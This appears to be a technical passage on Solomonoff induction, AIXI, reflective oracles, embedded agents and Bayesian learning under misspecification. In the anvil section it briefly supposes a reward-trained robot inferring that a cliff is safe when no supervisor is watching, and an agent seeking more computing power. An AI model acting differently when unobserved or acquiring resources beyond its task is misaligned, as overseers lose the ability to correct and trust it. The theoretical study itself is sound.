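A finite number of unmarked errors does no harm. If *f* makes 1,000 wrong forecasts and is right from then on, a longer program can list those 1,000 histories and return "no forecast" for each, and the theorem applies to that program. We don't need to know which histories these are, because the proof only requires that such a program exists. No program can hold an infinite list, but *f* can still mark infinitely many exceptions if they follow a schedule that a program can calculate. The difficulty is with exceptions that keep occurring and that no program can predict.

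The program *f* must also finish its check, though Lattimore and colleagues require this only on histories that actually occur. For example, a sequence might list programs, each followed by the first bit of its output, where every listed program prints something. *f* forecasts each output bit by running the program. It would run for ever on a program that prints nothing, but the sequence contains none, so the normalised mixture still learns to predict the outputs.

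A different sequence might record a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that doesn't. A rule could run each program and forecast 1 once the program halts. This rule is never wrong, but at every 0 it runs forever instead of returning "no forecast". No rule that always finishes can make the same forecasts, because it would solve the halting problem. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for rules of this kind. They list this as one of three open questions, and it still seems to be open.

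### Rules that give only odds

The second case in *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* is a partly random sequence, in which fair-coin bits alternate with bits from an uncomputable adversary. The open question is whether the forecasts for the coin bits settle at one half. The 2011 theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires *f* to name the right bit. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter still described the random case as open and thought a positive answer unlikely.

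Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, concludes that a modified predictor still learns the orderly part. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about randomised programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. It correctly answers whether a program's probability of printing 1 is above or below a given value, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. This avoids the contradiction behind the halting problem. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 or 0, and then print the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers at random, the program prints each bit half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

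With such an oracle, the mixture can belong to its own hypothesis class. The class then also contains the rival predictor that was missing earlier, which uses the rule's probabilities where the rule applies and the mixture's forecasts everywhere else. The two predictors can differ only where the rule applies, so the dominance bound limits how much worse the mixture does than the rival at those positions.

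Kusum's theorem also allows rules that give only a range. Let *l* and *u* be computable lower and upper limits on the chance that the next bit is 1, and let *d*ₜ be the distance by which the forecast at step *t* misses that range. For every source that respects the limits,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^{\,2}\Big]\;\le\;\big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2$$

where *K*(*l*, *u*) is the length of the shortest program for the limits and *C* is a constant. For a 100-bit program, and ignoring *C*, the forecasts miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average.

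These ranges cover some exceptions that nobody can mark. Suppose a rule breaks at random moments, and the chance of a break varies in an uncomputable way but never exceeds 1 per cent. The bit given by the rule then always has a 99 to 100 per cent chance of occurring, and the forecasts approach that range even if the breaks never stop. The result does not cover an adversary who chooses when the rule breaks, because the chance of a break at a chosen moment is 100 per cent. Kusum also proves a weaker property, calibration, that holds on every sequence. For example, if the predictor keeps giving 1 a probability between 70 and 80 per cent, the share of ones among the bits forecast this way approaches that range in the long run, when forecasts near the ends of the range are given less weight.

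Kusum states that this does not answer the question for the ordinary predictor. Vanessa Kosoy had already constructed a forecaster that learns incomplete descriptions of this general kind, but it is still unknown whether Solomonoff's own mixture can.

### How quickly the errors shrink

The 2011 theorem guarantees that the forecasts converge, but sets no limit on how long that takes. The mixture's error for each bit is the normalised probability it gives to the wrong value. When a *k*-bit program computes an entire sequence, the errors add up to at most *k* ln 2 plus a constant, or about 69 plus a constant for a 100-bit program. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether a similar bound might hold for a pattern, with the complexity of *f* in place of *k*.

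Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that it does not, even for the rule that every label is 0. For infinitely many values of *N*, some choice of *N* inputs makes the sum of the errors at least a constant times log *N*/(log log *N*)². This expression grows very slowly and is only about 10 at *N* = 2¹⁰²⁴, far more examples than any learner could see. The proof builds on Andreev and Kumok's result that the ratios **m**(*x*)/*M*(*x*) along a sequence can have an infinite sum even though they tend to zero.

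The squared errors do have a bounded sum, which limits how often the mixture can make an error of any given size. In the table, *c* is a constant that differs from row to row.

| What the predictor has to learn | Sum of errors | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A whole sequence computed by a *k*-bit program | at most *k* ln 2 + *c* | at most *k* ln 2 + *c* |
| A pattern that a *k*-bit program can check, among arbitrary bits | no constant bound | at most *c* · *k*⁴ · 2²ᵏ |
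| Labels from a *k*-bit classifier with limited running time | no constant bound | at most *c* · *k*³ · (log *k*)⁴ |
| Labels from a *k*-bit classifier, using a mixture that forecasts only labels | at most *k* ln 2 + *c* | at most *k* ln 2 + *c* |

For a general pattern with a 100-bit program, the bound on the squares is about 10⁶⁸ times a constant, which is too large to be useful in practice. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the bound has to be this large. For a classifier with a program of the same length, the bound is about two billion times a constant.

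The last row of the table describes a different predictor, which takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The classifier may be simple, but any realistic distribution over films would be very complicated. A mixture that forecasts only labels does not model the films, so it cannot offset bad forecasts of the labels with good forecasts of the films. Its total error depends only on the length of the classifier, and it does not need normalisation. However, the designer has to specify in advance which parts of the sequence are inputs, whereas the normalised mixture can find the orderly positions without that information.

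## What if the uncomputable part is the agent itself?

So far, the uncomputable parts of the world have been things that a predictor watches, such as a sealed box or a stream of arbitrary bits. AIXI, an agent that plans with Solomonoff induction, is itself uncomputable, so a world with a machine that runs AIXI contains something that no program can fully reproduce. The exception region may be only that machine, but the agent can never get away from it. If the machine's inner workings affect what the agent observes, the reach probability is 1 under every policy.

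### How hard AIXI is to compute

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI is not lower semicomputable. This puts AIXI outside its own hypothesis class, which contains every lower semicomputable environment. Being uncomputable would not be enough to exclude it, because the class includes the uncomputable mixture that AIXI uses for its forecasts.

The difference arises because AIXI has to compare actions. It needs the expected reward of each action given the history so far, which involves dividing one probability by another. A program can approach both probabilities only from below. Its estimate of the ratio rises when its estimate of the numerator increases and falls when its estimate of the denominator does, so the action that looks best may change many times.

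If one action is better, the estimates eventually put it ahead for good, although nobody can tell when this has happened. A quantity is limit computable if a program's guesses eventually settle on it in this way. If two actions are exactly tied, the estimates may keep switching between them forever. A version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best avoids this switching, because it can keep its current choice until another looks clearly better.

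| Object | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Any environment in AIXI's class | approach its probabilities from below |
| AIXI with a margin of error ε | make guesses that eventually stop changing |
| Exact AIXI | neither |

Wyeth and Hutter add that exact AIXI may be as hard as the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle.

A mirror causes no difficulty, because the environment programs in AIXI's formula receive the agent's actions as input. A program for a room with a mirror can read the action and draw the arm moving without working out why AIXI chose that action. The assumption fails when the agent's observations depend on an AIXI calculation whose result is not in that input, as would happen if a sensor displayed the machine's half-finished calculations or if the room contained a second AIXI.

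### Two AIXIs in one room

Suppose a factory installs two robots that both run AIXI. Each robot's environment includes the other, so the true environment is outside both hypothesis classes (neither learning problem is realizable). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the robots' forecasts then need not converge to the truth. Their behaviour is also not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither robot could gain by changing only its own policy.

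Adding the missing policies by hand does not solve the problem. Suppose each robot has a list of policies that the other might follow. The first robot's best response is missing from the second robot's list, so the designer adds it. This changes the second robot's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may be missing from the first robot's list. Adding that policy changes the first robot's beliefs, and the process starts again. Game theorists say that beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some weight to what will actually happen. To guarantee this, the designer needs a class of policies that already contains the best responses of agents who use it.

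The robots may still predict each other fairly well. Their class contains computable approximations of AIXI, and the dominance bound limits how much worse the mixture can predict than any of them. But perhaps no program predicts the other robot well. Even if one does, as the record grows, the robot may need longer, more accurate approximations, so it may never settle on one hypothesis about the other.

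### The anvil problem

A well-known objection to AIXI is that a robot running it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a video game player who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player. Similarly, AIXI's formula treats its actions as coming from outside the environment. AIXI plans its actions up to the horizon, including those after the anvil falls. None of its hypotheses includes the possibility that it will stop choosing, and this would still be true if AIXI were made computable.

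Critics argue that AIXI would also underestimate the danger. It can consider the hypothesis that after the anvil falls, its observations will go blank and every later reward will be zero. But it has never seen this happen, and a program that reproduces the history and then switches to a blank stream needs extra instructions for the switch. If these take 20 bits, the odds against the hypothesis start at about a million to one. Allowing programs to halt does not obviously help, since an instruction to halt also adds length.

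Defenders reply that AIXI doesn't need a special concept of death. For the agent, being dead is equivalent to observing nothing and receiving a fixed reward for ever, which is a computable environment. They accept that an agent that hasn't yet learned what anvils do might make a fatal mistake, as a child might. They add that an agent controlling a robot can learn about its hardware by watching itself, for example by seeing its hand hold a pen or noticing that its arm stops when someone unplugs the motor.

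This reply also weakens the argument about the extra 20 bits. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the robot's history simulates the room, including the camera and its cable, and reads the observations off the cable. In that simulation a crushed camera sends nothing, so the blank stream follows from the simulated physics. The program would need the extra instructions to produce an ordinary picture after the crash. Whether AIXI expects a blank stream therefore depends on which kind of program best explains its past.

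AIXI would still plan as if it could go on choosing afterwards. This does no harm if it expects zero reward whatever it chooses, because all its plans for that period then have the same value. Suppose the robot expects a total reward of 1,000 over the rest of its life, and expects what it would learn from dropping the anvil to be worth 5. If it thinks dropping the anvil has a 1 per cent chance of ending its rewards for good, the expected loss is 10 and it leaves the anvil alone. At 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 1 and it drops the anvil. Safety depends on whether the robot's estimate is high enough before it can first drop the anvil.

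Defenders suggest teaching the robot about danger with small punishments before giving it much freedom. Critics answer that the robot may draw the wrong lesson. If a supervisor presses a button whenever it goes near a cliff, it may notice that the punishment depends on the supervisor pressing the button and conclude that the cliff is safe when nobody is there. It might also suspect a large reward at the bottom. Both problems affect any agent that learns from reward, including one that knows it is a physical object.

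### Changes to the machine

AIXI can learn about many kinds of damage without knowing that it runs on a computer. Suppose technicians rewire the robot after its thousandth action so that the command for the left arm moves the right arm. AIXI can treat this as an environment in which the command has a different effect from then on. The hypothesis class includes that environment as long as a program could calculate the effects of the rewiring. If no program could, no computable learner could fully predict them either.

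In a harder case, the technicians interfere with the calculation, so that the machine sends the command "right" when AIXI would have chosen "left". AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward, but this definition does not settle what it should do after an action it would not have chosen. The simplest extension is for the agent to choose its best next action given what actually happened. But the agent then treats the altered actions as ordinary choices, so it learns nothing from them about the link between its circuits and its actions.

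In another extension, the agent recalculates what it would have chosen at every past step and compares this with what its camera shows. It can then discover that its choices and its visible movements differ whenever someone tampers with its circuits, and infer that an anvil would make them differ permanently. The agent in effect treats the tampering as part of the environment. If μ is the original environment and *f* is the rule by which the technicians change the agent's commands, the combined environment applies *f* to each chosen action and passes the result to μ. If μ and *f* are both computable, so is the combination.

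This repair assumes that the machine computes AIXI exactly when nobody interferes, but a real machine would only approximate it. As the approximation improved, the agent might recalculate its old choices, find that some were poor, and mistake them for the results of tampering. If more computing power reduced these apparent errors, the agent might seek more of it, though nobody has proved that it would.

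A machine's calculations can also matter to others directly. Suppose a trader can read an agent's program and will deal only with agents whose program commits them to keeping their promises. AIXI evaluates only the effects of the actions it outputs, so it cannot choose to reason in a way that would win the trader's trust. AIXI has no program to read, but its computable version, AIXI*tl*, does. AIXI*tl* needs far more steps per cycle than any program it considers, so, like AIXI, it is outside the class of programs it considers.

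One reply is that people would do no better if a doctor treated them only after seeing a particular pattern in their brain scan. Designers could also let the agent choose what to compute next and count that choice as an action. The agent could then learn which computations make others trust it, but the procedure that makes these choices would still be outside its model of the world.

### Treating actions as bits to predict

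The anvil debate has produced few theorems. Wyeth and Hutter tried to make the commonly asserted failures precise by studying a variant called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI forecasts only its percepts, meaning its observations and rewards. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole record of actions and percepts, as if the same laws produced both. For a history *h* and a next action *a*, its forecast of the percept *e* is

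$$\xi(e\mid ha)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}\;\nu_i(e\mid ha)$$

where the hypotheses νᵢ have prior weights *w*ᵢ. The fraction is the updated weight of a hypothesis. It rises if the hypothesis gave a high probability to the agent's own actions, including the one it is now considering.

For example, suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a room with a red button and a blue button. Under one, the agent presses red 90 per cent of the time, and the room pays a dollar whichever button it presses. Under the other, the agent presses red 10 per cent of the time, and the room never pays. Ordinary AIXI expects 50 cents from either button, because it doesn't treat its actions as evidence about the room. Joint AIXI expects 90 cents if it presses red and 10 cents if it presses blue, so it presses red, even though the choice of button doesn't affect the payment under either hypothesis.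 Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives its choice as the reward. Each reward copies the action before it, and Solomonoff's plain mixture can fail on such copying sequences. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards tends to zero, so its total log loss on the rewards grows without limit. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its class contains the copying environment. If that environment has a prior weight of 2⁻³⁰, AIXI's total log loss on the rewards is at most 30 bits, whatever actions it takes.

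As in the prediction case, most of the lost probability goes to silence, which here means the record ends before the reward arrives. This could mislead a planner. Suppose 100 rounds remain, and the agent believes that choosing 1 now has a 40 per cent chance of ending the record, while every other choice, including 1 in later rounds, is safe. Choosing 1 every time has an expected reward of 0.6 × 100 = 60, but choosing 0 now and 1 afterwards gives 99. The agent would therefore choose 0, although 1 always gives a higher reward.

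The theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions, so it does not show that joint AIXI ever faces such a choice. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a deployed agent would pick its own actions and might never produce the harmful sequence. They don't know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Any computable way of choosing actions in the copying environment would give a computable record, which the mixture learns to predict. But joint AIXI's policy is uncomputable, so this argument does not apply to it.

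If the environment is deterministic and lower semicomputable, and keeps producing percepts, the normalised mixture's forecasts of the correct percepts tend to 1 for every infinite sequence of actions. A program can work out each percept from the history by approximating the probability of every possible percept from below and waiting until one rises above one half, which must be the correct one. The theorem on selected bits therefore applies, with the actions as the arbitrary bits.

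This covers a room where the reward always equals the action, but not one where it does so 90 per cent of the time. It also concerns only forecasts and does not show that the agent chooses well. Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that keeps each hypothesis's rule for percepts but updates the weights on percepts alone. They show that its probabilities are always at least a constant fraction of those given by ordinary AIXI's mixture. Its total loss in the copying environment is therefore limited, which suggests that joint AIXI's failure comes from treating actions as evidence.

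### Reflective oracles

A more ambitious repair is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the agent. Giving every program a halting oracle is not enough, because an AIXI that planned over these stronger programs would again be harder to compute than they are. The reflective oracle from Kusum's theorem avoids this, because its questions can be about programs that consult the same oracle. The construction has four steps:

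1. Every program may toss coins and ask the oracle whether a program's chance of printing 1 after a given history exceeds some number. If the program may run for ever, the oracle answers as if this chance were a fixed value *q*. For example, if the program prints 1 with a probability of 30 per cent, prints 0 with 50 per cent and otherwise runs for ever, *q* can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. Another program can find *q* by repeated halving. It asks whether *q* is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow *q* down to an interval of about a thousandth. Every program now gives a complete forecast, with no probability left over for silence.
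3. A program with access to the oracle can combine all these forecasts into a mixture that gives simpler programs more weight. This mixture belongs to its own hypothesis class.
4. To choose between two actions, the agent asks about a program that prints 1 with probability ½ + (*V*₁ − *V*₂)/2, where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the actions' expected rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If the answer is that the probability exceeds one half, it takes the first action, and otherwise the second. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either choice is fine.

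The last step removes the difficulty with ties that makes exact AIXI hard to compute. The agent is now a program with access to the oracle, and so is any world that combines one or more such agents with a computable environment. If both factory robots use this design, each robot's class of environments contains the true one, and their forecasts of each other converge. If the world containing both robots has an 800-bit program, each robot's mixture loses at most about 800 bits more than a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, however long the robots interact.

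Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, proved that such an oracle can exist even though its answers affect the programs they are about, and used it to construct a reflective version of AIXI. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can produce better and better approximations to reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an advantage over ordinary AIXI and call the approach "perhaps underappreciated".

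The design still assumes unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter consider its main limitation. They also say it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. The robots must consult the same oracle, but the definition allows many, since *q* in the example can take any value from 0.3 to 0.5. The class now includes the agent, but it need not include other uncomputable objects, such as Dai's sealed box. A reflective oracle may give either answer for a program that never finishes, so it is not required to solve the halting problem.

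### The agent as part of the universe

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still treats its own actions as coming from outside. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation by making each hypothesis a program for a whole universe, which produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent predicts both, then chooses actions as joint AIXI does, by considering what each action would imply about which universe it is in. Its hypothesis class, unlike joint AIXI's, contains the universe it lives in. With a reflective oracle, this remains true even if the agent plans over an infinite horizon.

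These hypotheses can also represent the agent's destruction. If a program stops before producing another action or percept, the framework can assign the missing probability to a special symbol that means the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. This answers the complaint that no hypothesis describes the end of the agent, but the agent may still give such a hypothesis too little weight before it takes an action that would destroy it.

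Treating the agent as part of the universe also changes how it deals with similar agents. Suppose two robots run the same 1,000-bit program. Describing each program separately takes about 2,000 bits, but describing it once and noting that both robots run it may take only a few bits more than 1,000. A prior that favours short programs therefore favours universes where the agents are alike, and each robot can use its own choices to predict the other's.

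This can make cooperation worthwhile. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each robot gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A robot that believes its twin will make the same choice with probability *s* expects 3*s* from cooperating and *s* + 5(1 − *s*) from defecting, so it cooperates if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A robot that treats its twin's choice as independent of its own always defects.

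*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also introduces a new oracle, which answers questions about the forecasts of a mixture whose programs may consult the same oracle, such as whether the next bit has a greater than 60 per cent chance of being 1. In the earlier example, this oracle leaves out the 20 per cent of cases in which the program runs for ever, instead of dividing them between 0 and 1. This is closer to Solomonoff induction, but all agents must use the same prior, and a program may ask only a limited number of questions for each bit it prints and must fix that number before asking any.

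Exact planning can take infinitely many questions, so an agent with this oracle can only look a limited number of steps ahead and must accept a small error. Its world stays in the hypothesis class even if the number of steps grows and the error shrinks over time. But an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead can fail in a computable environment. For some choice of universal computer, which determines its prior, it never converges on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though its hypothesis class contains the true universe.

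Even perfect planning does not remove this dependence on prior beliefs. An agent may believe that any departure from its routine leads to disaster, and so never collect the evidence that would correct this belief. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can also get stuck if it takes a departure as a sign that it is in a bad universe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response.

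The framework still assumes unlimited computation and exact Bayesian updating over one unbroken history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares its agents to foundation models, the large neural networks behind current AI systems, which can also learn to predict actions and observations. But developers train these networks by gradually adjusting them on batches of separate examples. It is an open problem whether such training can reliably approximate Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simple universes.

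## When does a small modelling error spoil what a Bayesian learner believes elsewhere?

The guarantees for Solomonoff induction mostly concern forecasts, but an agent that plans also needs sound beliefs, for example about how likely a rare accident is. Exceptions in one part of a learner's data might lead it to wrong conclusions about the part where its assumption holds. Statisticians have long studied this problem, because nearly every statistical model is slightly wrong. Their examples are computable, but the difficulty is the same for any Bayesian learner whose hypothesis class leaves out the truth.

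### Where the beliefs end up

A learner's posterior is the weights it gives its hypotheses after seeing the data. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior concentrates on those closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, meaning those that lose the fewest extra bits per observation. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the result for a finite list of hypotheses and independent observations from one fixed distribution. If every hypothesis has a positive prior weight and a finite divergence, and one hypothesis is closer to the truth than all the others, the weight of that hypothesis tends to one.

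*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a heuristic argument for why this particular measure of closeness matters. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If μ is the true distribution and *w*ₙ is a hypothesis's weight after *n* observations, then for large *n*

$$\log_2\frac{w_n(\nu_1)}{w_n(\nu_2)}\;\approx\;\log_2\frac{w_0(\nu_1)}{w_0(\nu_2)}+n\,\big[D(\mu\,\|\,\nu_2)-D(\mu\,\|\,\nu_1)\big]$$

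where *D* is the divergence per observation. A difference of only 0.01 bits shifts the odds by about 100 bits over 10,000 observations, which is enough to overwhelm almost any prior.

The learner can become just as confident when both hypotheses are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers a learner who thinks that a coin lands heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, when it is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80 per cent by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by 100 or more about a third of the time, and the learner then favours one hypothesis by at least 4¹⁰⁰ to one.

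*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends Berk's conclusion to many infinite classes, under further conditions. For a realizable problem, the usual requirement is that the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples of misspecified problems in which the corresponding requirement is not enough.

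### The closest hypothesis can give bad advice

Suppose a waterworks records each day whether demand is high, demand is low or a main bursts. A learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses:

| | Truth | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a burst | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Chance of high demand on other days | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Divergence from the truth, in bits per day | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.0290 |

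Hypothesis A is wrong only about the rare event, and it is the closer of the two to the truth. After 1,000 days, the log odds in its favour average about 24 bits, or roughly 15 million to one.

Suppose a safety valve costs $1 a day and prevents $10,000 of damage from each burst. The true expected damage without the valve is $10 a day, so the valve is worth buying. Under hypothesis A, the expected damage is only 10 cents a day, so the learner doesn't buy the valve and loses an average of $9 a day. Hypothesis B would have led to the right decision. Bursts are rare, so they contribute little to the divergence, but the decision depends almost entirely on them.

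Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give a more extreme example. A learner that assumes a bell curve ends up with the right mean and standard deviation, whatever the true distribution. It puts the chance of a result at least six standard deviations from the mean at about two in a billion. For some distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance is 1 in 36, about 14 million times higher. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that the data would soon reveal such a distribution, but they point out that a distribution may look like a bell curve in the middle and have fatter tails, and a reasonable amount of data may not reveal the difference.

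Misspecification also makes the learner's stated uncertainty unreliable. In a realizable problem with plenty of data, a 95 per cent posterior interval usually contains the true value about 95 per cent of the time. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that this no longer holds for the closest value in a misspecified problem, because the posterior's width then differs from the sampling error.

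### When half the data are too easy

In the waterworks example, the learner at least finds the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen ran simulations in which a learner failed to find it for a long time. In the main simulation, each data point had 50 inputs and one output, which was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. The learner averaged over linear models that used the first *p* inputs, for every *p* from 0 to 50. All these models assumed equally strong noise at every point.

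Grünwald and van Ommen broke this assumption by tossing a fair coin for each data point. If it landed heads, they set all the inputs and the output to exactly zero, so about half of the data had no noise. That share is too large for the experiment to show what rare exceptions would do. But these points look harmless, because they lie exactly on the line that the learner should find. The closest hypothesis in the class still uses just the first four inputs, and no other predictor has a lower expected squared error.

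The learner did very well without the noise-free points. With them, it favoured models with far too many inputs, and its squared error was about three times the best achievable until it had seen about 100 data points. It eventually recovered, but more slowly when it had 100 inputs to choose from instead of 50. The experimenters suspect that with unlimited inputs it would never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved in 2007 that a Bayesian learner can fail to recover in a more artificial classification problem.

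The trouble arises because the learner forecasts with a weighted average of hypotheses, which may not resemble any one of them. In a version of the experiment with a single input and its powers, for example, the right curve is flat, but complicated curves can pass close to most of the data, so the learner underestimates the noise. At an input of zero, all the powers are zero, and the learner makes a very confident forecast, which is correct for half of the data. This lowers its log loss there by more than its wrong curve raises it elsewhere. The average therefore has a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, but a much higher squared error.

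Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. After about 90 data points, the average had a lead so large that its probability under the learner's own prior was below e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A learner could therefore treat a large lead as a warning that its model is wrong. The dominance bound can't serve as a warning here, because it limits log loss and the learner's log loss is excellent.

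Their remedy is to learn more slowly. If *L*(θ) is the probability that hypothesis θ gives to the data, the adjusted posterior is

$$w(\theta\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;w(\theta)\,L(\theta)^{\eta}$$

where η is the learning rate. Ordinary Bayesian updating has η = 1, and a learner with η = 0 never changes its mind. At η = 0.5, 100 data points have roughly the influence of 50.

Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate by trying values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log loss of predicting each next point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It picks the rate with the lowest total. A single hypothesis cannot benefit from averaging, so a low total means that most of the weight is on hypotheses that are good individually. In the main experiment, the chosen rate was usually close to 0.4, and the overfitting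 disappeared. SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as it did without the noise-free points, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information.

Choosing η by the usual Bayesian method did not work because it left η too high, and several standard methods of model selection also had serious problems. However, Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose a harsh test. The effect was smaller when the easy points had a little noise, and one common prior avoided it until they increased the share of easy points. They leave open how often real data cause this problem.

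Statisticians still disagree about how to set the learning rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) describes several competing methods, including SafeBayes, and proposes another. A single rate widens or narrows the whole posterior at once, and *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* notes that this cannot in general give every parameter the right uncertainty.

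### Nearly identical models with opposite conclusions

The noise-free points were a large departure from the learner's assumptions. Whether a small departure does much harm depends on how we measure "small". Owhadi and colleagues begin with a case where small errors are harmless. A bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in a row, so the chance that it is the always-heads coin is 1/(1 + 101/1024), or 91 per cent. If the ordinary coins actually land heads 49 per cent of the time, the right answer is 93 per cent. A learner who assumes they are fair and also miscounts them as 99 still gets 91 per cent.

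The results can be very different when measurements are on a continuous scale. In another of their examples, a learner wants to know the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and sees one measurement, very close to 0.5. The first model is a family of distributions with a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Almost all of the probability lies near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. The posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5.

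The second model is the same except that, in a tiny interval around 0.5, it divides the probability density by a billion unless θ is at least 0.999. The interval can be made so narrow that the two models give every event almost the same probability. But the measurement fell inside the interval. Only the distributions with θ of at least 0.999 explain it tolerably well, so their combined weight rises from 0.1 per cent to about 99.9 per cent, and the estimate of the mean jumps to nearly 1. A third model, built in the same way, gives an estimate of nearly 0.

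One theorem shows that a small modelling error can spoil the estimate for almost any model of a continuous quantity. However small the error and however much data there is, if the measurements are precise enough, some models within that distance of the original push the estimate to the top of the range that the original prior allowed, and others push it to the bottom.

An obvious objection is that nobody would build such a model, since the gap has to surround a measurement that the modeller has not yet seen. Owhadi and colleagues reply that studies of sensitivity to the prior always look for the worst prior given the data. They also argue that the instability comes from the same source as learning. To show this, they estimate the chance that a quantity between 0 and 1 is at least 0.75, when the prior fixes only its average mean, at 0.375. Before any data, no such prior can put the chance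 above 0.5. They then require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. For very precise measurements, the highest possible estimate after the data is

$$\frac{1}{1+1/\alpha^{2}}$$

If α = 1, the estimate stays at 0.5, but the learner can't learn anything because every hypothesis explains the data equally well. The estimate can reach 0.8 if α = 2 and 0.99 if α = 10. If the factor α applies to each data point separately, it compounds, so with a tolerance of 1 per cent per point, the upper limit on the estimate is above 0.9999 after 500 points.

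I think the theorems show that closeness in this sense guarantees very little, not that Bayesian learners usually go wrong. An accidental error is unlikely to fall exactly where the next measurement will. The theorems also require extremely precise measurements when the prior fixes many features of the distribution. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, give a formula for priors that fix the distribution of the first *k* moments (the averages of the quantity and its powers). For *k* = 1, the formula guarantees that some prior raises the estimated mean from 0.5 to 0.9 once the measurement is accurate to about a millionth. For *k* = 10, it guarantees this only once the measurement is accurate to about 10⁻⁴⁴. They also remark that the brittleness does not seem to be mainly a fault of Bayesian methods.

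The same sensitivity can help a designer. If the truth lies outside the hypothesis class, the designer can add it with a millionth of the prior weight. This barely changes the prior, but under standard conditions the learner now converges on the truth.

### Allowing for data that are only nearly right

*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) traces the problem to the way a learner updates. Ordinary updating scores each hypothesis by how likely it was to produce exactly the observed data, which is the wrong measure if something has slightly corrupted the data. The paper proposes a coarsened posterior, based on how likely each hypothesis was to produce data close to those observed.

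Calculating this directly is slow, but there is a shortcut when relative entropy (another name for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures closeness. The learner raises each likelihood to the power

$$\zeta_n=\frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}$$

where *n* is the number of data points and α is now a constant that sets the tolerance. This resembles a lower learning rate, but the power keeps falling as data accumulate, so the data never count for more than about α points.

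Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a fair coin that seems to land heads 51 per cent of the time because of recording errors. The learner gives equal prior weight to "the coin is fair" and "the coin has some other chance of heads". By their formulas, after 100,000 flips with 51 per cent heads, ordinary updating leaves a chance of about one in two million that the coin is fair. A coarsened posterior that tolerates shifts of about 0.02 (α = 1,250) still gives 96 per cent. It remains sensitive to larger errors, and with 56 per cent heads its probability for a fair coin falls to about 0.4 per cent.

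The disadvantage is that the learner always remains somewhat uncertain, so if the coin really did have a 51 per cent chance of heads, no amount of data would convince it. The designer also has to choose the tolerance in advance. In one of Miller and Dunson's simulations, with 10,000 data points, any α between 100 and 1,200 led to much the same correct answer. But *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and Lai, 2026) objects that finding a suitable value can take dozens of long computations. In its experiments, coarsening was often robust but failed in some simple situations, and the paper notes that coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness.

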